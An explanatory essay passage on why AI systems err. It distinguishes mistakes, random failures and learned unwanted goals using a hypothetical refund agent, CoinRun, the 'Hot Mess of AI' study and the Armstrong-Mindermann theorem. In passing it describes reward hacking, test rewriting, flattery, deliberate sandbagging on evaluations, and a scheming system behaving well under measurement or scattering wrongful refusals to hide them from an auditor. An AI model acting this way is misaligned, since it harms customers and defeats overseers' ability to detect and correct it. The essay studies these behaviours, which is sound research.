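One rule caused many of the wrongful fraud findings. When an employer reported wages for a whole quarter, the agency spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, would appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming to be out of work. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency attributed 72 per cent of the 6,872 reversals in one batch, or about 4,950 cases, to this practice.

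MiDAS therefore had all three sources of scale, even though it did not learn. It made tens of thousands of decisions, and a single bad rule led to thousands of errors. It also made errors faster than people could correct them, because faulty notices left many claimants unaware of the accusation until after the appeal deadline.

Some of these errors did not require automation, because people who follow the same bad instruction also make correlated errors. Agency staff could apply the same logic trees by hand, and the batch in which one rule explained 72 per cent of reversals consisted of cases with some staff involvement. The investigators' lower reversal rate suggests that human review helped, but the investigators may have received cases with better evidence.

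Learning makes errors harder to find and more likely to be shared between systems. The U.S. Department of Labor could identify and forbid the averaging rule because it was a written practice. If the refund agent refuses claims because of something it picked up in training, there may be no written rule to find. Two rule-based systems usually share a bad rule only if somebody gives it to both, but separately trained language models can arrive at the same wrong answers without anyone intending it.

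### Repairing every copy at once

When one fault affects every copy of a system, there is a real advantage in that one repair can fix them all. The shop would have to correct 250 clerks one by one, and some would forget. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Waymo updated all 3,067 recalled cars between 5 and 17 November. Nobody could retrain that many human drivers so quickly.

But an inadequate repair also reaches every copy. Officials in Austin reported at least three more incidents after the update. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, counted 24 incidents there by January. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, was looking into incidents on 12 and 14 January.

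Fixing a system also doesn't help the people it has already harmed. Michigan switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 but didn't finish reviewing the old ones until August 2017, when it was still refunding more than $20.8 million. The refund agent's errors are easier to undo. Once the shop knows the agent has been misreading dates, it can correct the format, rerun every refused claim through the agent and pay the customers it should have paid.

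## Mistakes, wrong goals and random failures

The shop has to know what kind of error its refund agent is making before it can choose a repair. Correcting the date format helps only if the agent misreads dates. It won't help if the agent refuses valid claims because it has learned to keep conversations short. If the agent refuses a few valid claims by chance, the shop may only need to run each refused claim a second time.

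### Three kinds of error

An agent that refuses a valid claim because it misreads 03/04 as 4 March makes a *mistake*, since the refusal serves neither its learned objective nor the intended one. If it refuses the claim to end the conversation, that is *goal-directed misbehaviour*, since the refusal serves its learned objective. A *random failure* comes from chance in how the system produced one output, so another attempt at the same case may well succeed. It serves no goal, and no lasting false belief or lack of skill explains it.

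A language model's errors are partly random because the software usually picks each next piece of text at random, using the probabilities the model gives each option. An unlucky choice near the start can send a long answer in the wrong direction, so two runs on the same claim can end differently.

James Reason left failures due to chance out of his definition of human error, and it makes sense to keep them separate here too. A slip, such as driving out of habit past a fish store where you meant to stop, tends to recur in the same circumstances, so it counts as a mistake. The distinction isn't always clear, because a lack of skill may only make a chance failure more likely.

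Running the same claim many times helps identify random failures, but it doesn't distinguish a mistake from an unwanted goal. If the shop runs the claim for the broken kettle 100 times, an agent that always misreads the date will refuse it every time, and so will an agent that always tries to end conversations early. An agent that fails at random might refuse it three times.

### Where unwanted goals come from

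A system can learn an unwanted goal because its training objective was wrong. The refund agent, for example, was rewarded for closing cases, so it also earned a reward when it wrongly refused a refund and the customer gave up. Earning a reward in a way the developers did not want is usually called *reward hacking*, and the remedy is to improve the reward.

A system can also learn an unwanted goal from a correct training objective. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns a goal that matches the objective in the training cases, then competently pursues that goal in new cases where the two differ.

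The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the player, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on game levels with a coin always at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agent could earn it only by getting the coin. But in training, going to the end earned the same reward as getting the coin.

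Langosco and colleagues distinguished this failure, in which the agent skillfully avoids every obstacle but goes to the wrong place, from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

In a later experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way didn't seek out the moved coin, and mostly picked it up in passing. It still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, so its success rate alone would have made it look like it was trying to get the coin but wasn't very good at it. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

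More varied training corrects this fault. Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ran past it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues spread the coins over only the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. But these researchers knew which feature to vary. If every valid claim in the refund agent's practice cases happened to include a photograph, the agent might learn to pay any claim that came with one, and the shop would have to notice the coincidence before it could correct the practice cases.

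### Trying to do the right thing

A system with the right goal can still do great harm. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, calls an AI aligned if it "is trying to do what you want". He allows that an aligned AI could make catastrophic mistakes, including moral errors that a philosophically sophisticated person would avoid, and could even kill everyone by mistake while trying to help. This is different from an AI that plots to kill everyone and hides the plot because it knows that people don't want this.

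The researcher Wei Dai objected that "trying to do what you want" is ambiguous. Suppose the refund agent tries to do whatever the shop wants, but wrongly thinks the shop wants it to refuse items without their original packaging. It is trying to please the shop, but it is also trying to refuse those items, which the shop does not want. Christiano would say that the agent is trying to do what the shop wants but is mistaken about what that is. Wei Dai asked how badly a system could misunderstand people's wishes before this description became false. Christiano accepted that his definition was imprecise and had no formal one to offer.

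The agent in this example makes a mistake, because its objective is to please the shop and its refusals don't do that. If the shop explained that packaging doesn't matter, the agent would have a reason to start paying, but an agent whose learned objective was to refuse such claims would not.

### When apparent incompetence comes from a wrong goal

The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the opposite warning, that what looks like a lack of skill may be the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal. Its example is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be bad at aiming or at interpreting images. Or perhaps all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and all the civilians were bareheaded, so it learned to shoot people in hats, and the child was wearing one. Better aim would make the drone safer if poor aim was the problem, but more dangerous if it had learned to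 target hats.

The essay applies this argument to language models. It says they hallucinate because training rewarded guessing, flatter users because people gave agreeable answers higher ratings, and rewrite software tests because training rewarded passing them. In each case, it argues, the model was capable of the right behaviour, which was to write "I don't know", disagree with the user or leave the tests alone.

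That argument would attribute every wrong answer to a multiple-choice question to a wrong goal, because a model can print any of the letters A to D. A better test is whether the behaviour changes when the incentive does. GPT-5-mini stopped declining questions when Kalai and colleagues told it that wrong answers carried no penalty, so its guessing depends at least partly on the incentive. But four leading models kept guessing even when the penalties were so heavy that they scored worse than if they had never answered, which suggests that their estimates of their own accuracy are also poor. And a model can state false birthdays after the first stage of training, before anyone has rewarded it for guessing. Hallucination is therefore a poor example of an error caused only by a wrong goal.

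Flattery and rewritten tests are better examples of wrong goals, because training rewarded the unwanted behaviour. Deleting files is harder to classify. The essay concedes that a coding agent may sincerely try to help without understanding that the user wanted to keep the files, which would be a mistake.

A reader of the essay asked why ordinary buggy software wouldn't also count as misaligned if the word is defined so broadly. Goal-directed misbehaviour is a narrower category because the behaviour must serve a learned objective, and a typing error in a payroll program doesn't serve one.

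### Measuring whether errors repeat

Even if nobody can read a system's goal directly, researchers can check whether its errors repeat. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research fellowship run by Anthropic. They asked whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing goals that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that further no goal.

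They used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers to the same question scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance/error.

It is 0 if the system gives the same wrong answer every time, and approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from inconsistency.

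Take a question with three options, of which the first is correct. We write an answer as three numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0). A model that always chooses the second option has an average answer of (0, 1, 0). Its squared bias is

(0 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² + (0 − 0)² = 2,

and its variance is 0.

Another model chooses the right option 40 per cent of the time and each wrong one 30 per cent, so its average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Its squared bias is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. An option chosen with probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, so the variance is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.66. The error is 0.54 + 0.66 = 1.20, and the error-incoherence is 0.66/1.20 = 0.55. The table adds a third, much more accurate model.

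| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right 40%, each wrong option 30% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Right 90%, each wrong option 5% | 0.015 | 0.185 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The third model makes the fewest errors and has the highest error-incoherence. The measure describes the make-up of the error, whatever its size.

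### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were all available in the summer of 2025 and have since been superseded. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. They also used 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where unit tests check the solutions, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected.

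They collected at least 30 samples for every question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of worked examples before each question and took three answers with each set, so the variance includes the effects of both changing the examples and random sampling. For the leading models, they asked for a probability for each option instead of a single choice. Their main results use a logarithmic version of bias and variance, but the squared version shows the same trends.

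The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning or took more actions, on every task and for every leading model the researchers measured. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected, though the researchers chose that question because its variance was among the highest.

The results for model size were mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower bias and lower variance. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but rose on the hardest group, because variance fell more slowly than bias there. Results on GPQA were similar.

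In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers took this to mean that a model learns the right target before it learns to reach it reliably.

Averaging several attempts also lowered error-incoherence. When the probabilities from up to 32 attempts by o4-mini on GPQA were averaged, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. In the example with the 40 per cent model, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.66 to 0.066 and leave the squared bias at 0.54, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.55 to 0.11. Averaging doesn't help a model that always picks the same wrong option. It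 is also often impractical for an agent, which can't, for example, take back a payment to try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They still take unwanted goals seriously. They divide bias into two gaps, one between behaviour and the training objective, and one between the training objective and the intended one. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it will dominate where the training objective is poor, because greater capability reduces variance and the first gap but doesn't correct a bad reward. They therefore want relatively more research on reward hacking.

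### The argument over the word

RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* first objected to the word "incoherence", the study's original name for the measure. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled and ineffective. Under the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent although it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that always prints the same answer is perfectly coherent. RobertM saw no reason to expect a superintelligent system with a high incoherence score to be unable to pursue a harmful goal.

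He also thought the abstract was selective about which results on size it emphasized. On one benchmark, the error-incoherence of the Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He considered the small imitation models weak evidence too, because their bias came from a lack of ability, not from an unwanted goal.

One of the study's authors replied that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study did not measure how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single long run are similar. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence.

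Another author apologised for the blog post, which the team had put together much more hastily than the paper, but he defended the paper. He argued that developers train models to make fewer errors without trying to influence how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance. What those errors will look like is therefore an open question, and measurements may answer it better than thought experiments. He added that two of the three comparisons between intelligence and error-incoherence showed a robust positive relationship.

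The two comparisons with positive results are the weaker ones, though. One is the experiment with tiny imitation models. The other is a survey of 15 people, some of whom listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions, while others ranked them by intelligence or coherence. The third comparison, the only one that measured real language models, had mixed results. The evidence supports the milder claim, which the paper also makes, that larger models are not consistently more coherent in their errors.

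The revised post uses "error incoherence" in most places and calls the results "a piece of evidence" instead of "evidence". A heading that denied "supercoherence" now says only that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. The post also replaces a point about the dangers of unpredictability with one about the limits of the method, which needs questions with well-defined answers and reveals little about hidden or open-ended goals. But the summary at the top still says that incoherence, rather than "systematic misalignment", increasingly dominates failures. The abstract on the ICLR conference page for *The Hot Mess of AI* also still uses "incoherence" without "error".

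### Whether long reasoning causes the scatter

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the main result. One reader thought the result was obvious because harder tasks produce more ordinary errors, so the share of error due to variance must rise unless unwanted goals become more common at the same rate.

A model's false beliefs can play the same role as unwanted goals in this argument. Suppose that in any set of 100 three-option questions, a model has five false beliefs, each of which makes it choose the same wrong option on one question every time. On an easy set, it always gets the other 95 right, so its error-incoherence is 0. On a hard set, it also answers another 50 inconsistently, choosing the right option 40 per cent of the time and each wrong one 30 per cent. Its total squared bias is then 5 × 2 + 50 × 0.54 = 37 and its variance is 50 × 0.66 = 33, so its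 error-incoherence is 0.47. The harder questions raised the error-incoherence without any change in the model's goals.

Pooling easy and hard tasks can be misleading. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that each agent's failed runs were 14 to 112 per cent longer than its successful ones across all tasks. But when different agents attempted the same task, the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. This result concerns success rather than consistency, so it doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, but it is a reason to compare runs on tasks of similar difficulty.

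To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Since both halves contained the same questions, difficulty can't fully explain the difference.

Another critic suggested that the questions might still be the cause. A short argument may make only one or two options plausible, while a longer one can reach almost any of them. The answers from long attempts at such a question would therefore vary more, whichever model made them. The critic accepted the correlation but denied that it was evidence about the models. Splitting at the median can't show whether the critic is right.

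Another reason for caution is that error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the study's researchers raised the reasoning budget. So more reasoning doesn't generally make errors more scattered. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is having difficulty. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) also reports that reasoning makes errors more consistent, which fits the budget experiment better than the headline result.

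### Several failures in one number

Another objection is that the measure combines failures with different causes. One commentator distinguished three causes. An agent may read an important instruction and lose track of it thousands of words later. It may never look for information it could have got by asking one question. Or it may have the relevant information and still choose badly because its values are wrong. The commentator predicted that the first cause would explain most of the rise with length, but offered no measurements.

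*Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports on 914 failures in which a coding agent's edits were at fault. In 29.1 per cent of them the agent thrashed about in confusion. These failures were more common in longer runs, though confusion may lengthen runs rather than result from their length. In another 10.6 per cent, the agent wrote a nearly correct repair and then spoiled it with further changes. This share was about 10 or 11 per cent in both short and long runs. Reminding a confused agent of its original instruction might help, but an agent that spoils its own repairs needs to know when to stop editing.

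### Why consistency does not reveal the goal

A consistent error need not serve a goal. The refund agent that misreads 03/04 every time has a squared bias of 2, no variance and no unwanted goal. Language models make many such errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that these are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites a finding by Ding (2026) that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 per cent of the hard science questions on which more than 80 per cent of its answers agreed. A false belief is enough to explain answers like these.

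An inconsistent error can also serve a goal. Suppose the refund agent has learned to keep conversations short, and this makes it refuse a given valid claim in one attempt out of ten. Its average answer is 0.9 for "pay" and 0.1 for "refuse". The squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the variance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the error-incoherence is 0.9. By this measure the agent is mostly a hot mess, although all its wrong refusals serve the same unwanted goal.

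| | Errs on every attempt | Errs on some attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No unwanted goal | Misreads the date each time | Refuses after an unlucky draw |
| Unwanted goal | Always refuses to keep the conversation short | Refuses one time in ten to keep the conversation short |

The result also depends on which outcomes the researchers record. David Johnston, commenting on RobertM's critique, mentioned the CoinRun agent as an example of a wrong goal that produces consistent errors. The agent always heads for the end of the level, so its behaviour is consistent if we record where it goes. If we record only whether it gets the coin, and treat the levels as repeated attempts at one task, its results vary with the coin's position. It then succeeds 59 per cent of the time and has an error-incoherence of 0.59.

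Some goals call for inconsistency. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random, so an excellent player's moves will vary. A refund agent with the goal of hiding its wrongful refusals from an auditor might likewise scatter them at random.

Johnston still thought the measure was relevant, because a highly capable system with a wrong goal would usually identify the best way to pursue it and have no reason to vary its behaviour. Inconsistent errors in capable systems would therefore be some evidence against the fear that AI systems will become very competent before they acquire the right goals. A co-author of the study similarly argued that a scheming system would show up as bias, because it would keep steering towards the same unwanted outcome. RobertM replied that a deceptive system would behave well during the measurements, and any errors it made then might look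 like harmless noise. Johnston's inference is reasonable for systems that behave the same whether or not they are being tested, but even he called the study extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

Error-incoherence is more useful for deciding whether to try again. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim in 10 per cent of attempts, and its attempts are independent, a majority vote over five attempts cuts the chance of a wrong refusal to about 0.9 per cent. The vote works equally well whether chance or an unwanted goal caused the refusals, but it does not remove the goal.

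## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a mistake from a goal

A wrongful refusal costs the customer the price of a kettle whatever the reason for it, so the shop can't tell from the harm what the agent was trying to do. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because a system with the right objective may do harm by accident and one with the wrong objective may do none. People also tend to decide what they intended after they know the result, which lets them call almost any harm unintended. Großmann therefore wants people to set the standard in advance, and compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. A shop that has written down its 30-day rule can identify the wrongful refusals, but it still doesn't know whether the agent was trying to pay.

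Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an observer who knew what an agent would do in every possible situation could still attribute any goal to it. Watching the agent more closely is therefore not enough on its own to separate its mistakes from its goals.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent wants. The *planner*, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. Together they produce the policy, π:

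*p*(*R*) = π.

The observer sees only π. It is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

Their paper is about whether a machine could learn what humans want by watching them, given that humans forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs. The proof also applies to the refund agent, because it covers any policy that chooses from a finite set of actions, including policies that depend on the agent's whole history.

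Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives. The refund agent's record is therefore compatible with the goal of paying every valid claim, the goal of refusing every valid claim, or a goal unrelated to refunds.

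Three explanations are especially easy to construct. Suppose the agent refuses every valid claim with the delivery date written as 03/04. The table shows how each explanation accounts for one of these refusals.

| Explanation | Reward for paying | Reward for refusing | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent refuser | 0 | 1 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Incompetent granter | 0 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
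| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the rewards are |

The same construction works for any policy. The first explanation has a reward for whatever the agent does and a greedy planner, which takes the largest immediate reward. The second reverses both the reward and the planner. The third has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs of planner and reward *degenerate*.

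Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy. A machine built to give the agent what it wants can therefore do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever such a machine does, its shortfall will be at least half the largest possible under some possible reward function.

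### Why simplicity does not break the tie

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data, because infinitely many curves pass through the same points, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same approach with explanations of behaviour. They measured an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

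If a planner and reward fit the policy, running the planner on the reward generates the policy. Adding one short instruction to a program for the pair therefore gives a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are not much more complex than the policy either, because each can be built from it with a short instruction. Suppose the shortest program for the refund agent's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each added instruction takes 100 bits. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,900 bits and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100, so a preference for simplicity can hardly rule out the degenerate pairs.

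Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose we explain an agent's errors by saying that it wants to decide claims correctly but misreads some dates. An agent that wants to decide every claim wrongly, but always does what it believes will serve that goal worst, would also make errors only when it misreads a date. Nobody would believe the second explanation, but writing it down takes only two more minus signs, one on the goal and one on how the agent pursues it. If the shop repaired the agent by making it a perfect planner, the first agent would pay every valid claim and the second would refuse them all.

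These results are not all equally secure.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any policy under some planner | Proved |
| The three degenerate pairs fit any policy | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest | Proved if the description language is "reasonable" |
| The opposite reward is about equally simple | Proved under the same condition |
| The sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjecture |

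The condition is necessary because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express steps such as reversing a reward in a few symbols, but how few is a matter of intuition. The condition seems mild, since most programming languages can pick the largest number from a list with a short loop. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help identify the sensible explanation.

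The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. It rests on how much detail a sensible account of a person needs. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of every such bias in every situation.

But a complicated explanation can be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If a person or a trained network really pursues goals with flawed plans, the shortest program for its policy may contain those goals and plans. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain them too, and would be slightly longer. This good objection leaves the conjecture open. It doesn't make simplicity a reliable guide, though, because the sensible explanation would be only a few bits shorter than its mirror image, and a different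 choice of language could reverse that difference.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A customer who watches a clerk squint at a label and read out the wrong date will conclude that the clerk made a mistake, because the customer assumes that clerks seldom want to cheat people and that people seldom do the opposite of what they want. The second assumption is enough to rule out the mirror image.

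The wrong assumption can also break the tie in favour of the wrong answer. Many methods for inferring goals assume that an agent is *noisily rational*, which means that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. Then

probability of refusing / probability of paying = e^(value of refusing − value of paying).

If the refund agent misreads dates and refuses 99 out of 100 valid claims of this kind, the formula gives refusing an advantage of ln 99, or about 4.6. The observer would conclude that the agent strongly prefers to refuse. Noisy rationality can account for occasional slips, but an observer who assumes it will interpret a consistent mistake as a preference, much as low error-incoherence can look like a sign of a goal.

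Our usual assumptions may also fit AI systems poorly, because we formed those assumptions by dealing with people. If a person who could answer expert-level science questions miscounted the objects in a picture, we might suspect they did it deliberately, but some AI models with that ability make the same error unintentionally.

### Changing the case

Investigators can also run experiments on an AI system that would be impossible with a person. The shop can give its agent the same claim again with the date written as "3 April". If the agent now pays, it was probably misreading the date. The shop can also keep the original date but make refusals lead to longer conversations. An agent with the goal of keeping conversations short should then start paying, whereas an agent that misreads dates should keep refusing.

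These experiments only reveal more of the agent's policy, so someone could still argue that it wants to refuse claims with dates in figures and pay claims with dates in words, and that it does so competently. The experiments are useful because investigators assume that the agent's goal and planner stay the same between runs, and because they expect a proposed goal to predict the next result. A reward for "whatever the agent does" predicts nothing about an untested case. Assuming that the goal and planner stay the same is safer for software than for people, since the shop can start every run from an identical copy of the agent.

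Developers also know how they trained the system, which gives them evidence about its likely goals beyond its behaviour. They rewarded the refund agent for closing cases, which could easily have taught it a goal of keeping conversations short. They never rewarded it for refusing claims with dates written in figures, so a goal of refusing those claims is less likely.

With strong enough assumptions, experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal completely. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists these assumptions: the agent sees everything relevant, pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the experimenters are free to design those environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

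Even a competent agent with a known goal can be unpredictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average result. It knows exactly how each treatment works for ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. The table gives the share of these patients who do well, according to two models of the world that the AI might have learned.

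| | Ordinary patients, either model | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit all the observations, and an AI with either one would give ordinary patients treatment B. But with the second drug, it would choose B under the first model and A under the second. If that choice turned out badly, the cause would be a false belief that the AI's earlier behaviour could not have revealed. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can sometimes rule out a choice in advance, which is easier if the new condition was common in the original data. In this example, observers can't rule out either treatment.

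### Comparing what a model can do with what it does

Another way to distinguish inability from a lack of effort is to test the necessary skills separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define *goal-directedness* as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

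A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement contains random error. The researchers test how well the model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that well.

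Suppose there are four blocks. Two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres, and the tallest two average 17. A model that measures well enough to reach 16.8 centimetres, but builds towers of only 16.2, scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.67. A second model also builds towers of 16.2 centimetres, but it measures too poorly to build taller ones, so it scores 1. Only the first model is failing to use its full ability, and the height of the towers alone doesn't show this.

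In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all since replaced by newer ones. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

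The shop could use the same method and test its agent on reading dates alone. If the agent almost always reads 03/04 correctly in that test, but refuses claims as if it couldn't read dates, a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. That would not prove the agent has an unwanted goal, since it may apply the skill less reliably in a longer task. The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and such a goal could compete with careful measurement.

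A strategic system could also defeat the test. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with a hidden goal might fail an evaluation on purpose if failure served that goal. If the refund agent pretended it couldn't read dates, the shop would mistake its goal for incompetence.

### Recovering goals that researchers assigned

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) tested how much a computer can infer about an agent from its behaviour, using agents whose traits the researchers had assigned. They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters exploring a grid of rooms. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", the moral outlooks from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". The researchers then trained other programs to identify each character's motivation and belief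 system from records of its actions.

The programs identified the motivation correctly 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but the best one identified the belief system only 34.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for random guessing. Chaotic evil characters were the easiest to recognise, at 59.4 per cent. Helpful acts were harder to interpret, because a character might help someone out of kindness, because a rule required it, or to keep a balance between good and evil.

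The high accuracy for motivations is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the programs had information beyond behaviour. They learned from examples labelled with the right answers and chose from only four motivations. One language model also played every character, so the planner varied little. When Starace and Soule gave the same programs records from three other language models, accuracy fell to 59–64 per cent for motivations and 11–22 per cent for belief systems. A shop that trained a monitor on one refund agent therefore couldn't assume that the monitor would work on another.

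The 34 per cent figure also calls for some caution. One character meant to be chaotic evil reported a cruel prison warden to the authorities, yet scored 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. Starace and Soule say that such behaviour is common in their data and probably comes from Llama's safety training. Some of the programs' errors may therefore have occurred because Llama played its characters poorly, rather than because behaviour reveals too little. The experiment also used "belief system" to mean a moral outlook, so it did not test whether a program can distinguish an unwanted goal from a false belief about a delivery date.

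### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how an agent's internal workings can identify its goal when its behaviour cannot. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. She calls instead of folding, which fits either goal. If she wants the money, a program for her estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, the program estimates that chance from his confident play and calls if it is below one half.

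Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, if its variables meant what their names suggested. But a trained network's parameters don't have names, and researchers lack definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure either in an AI system. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the lack of definitions as a problem for mathematicians.

Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, to find its way through simple mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. It may have learned to collect keys for their own sake or wrongly assumed that it would need one, and its moves fit either explanation.

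The researchers then trained *probes*, small programs for reading particular facts from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and its destination, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. If a wrong move makes sense on a wrong internal map, a false belief is the more likely explanation. But a probe can also find information that a model stores and never uses. To rule that out, investigators would have to alter the internal map and see whether the model's moves changed with it.

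## How investigators find out why a model acted badly

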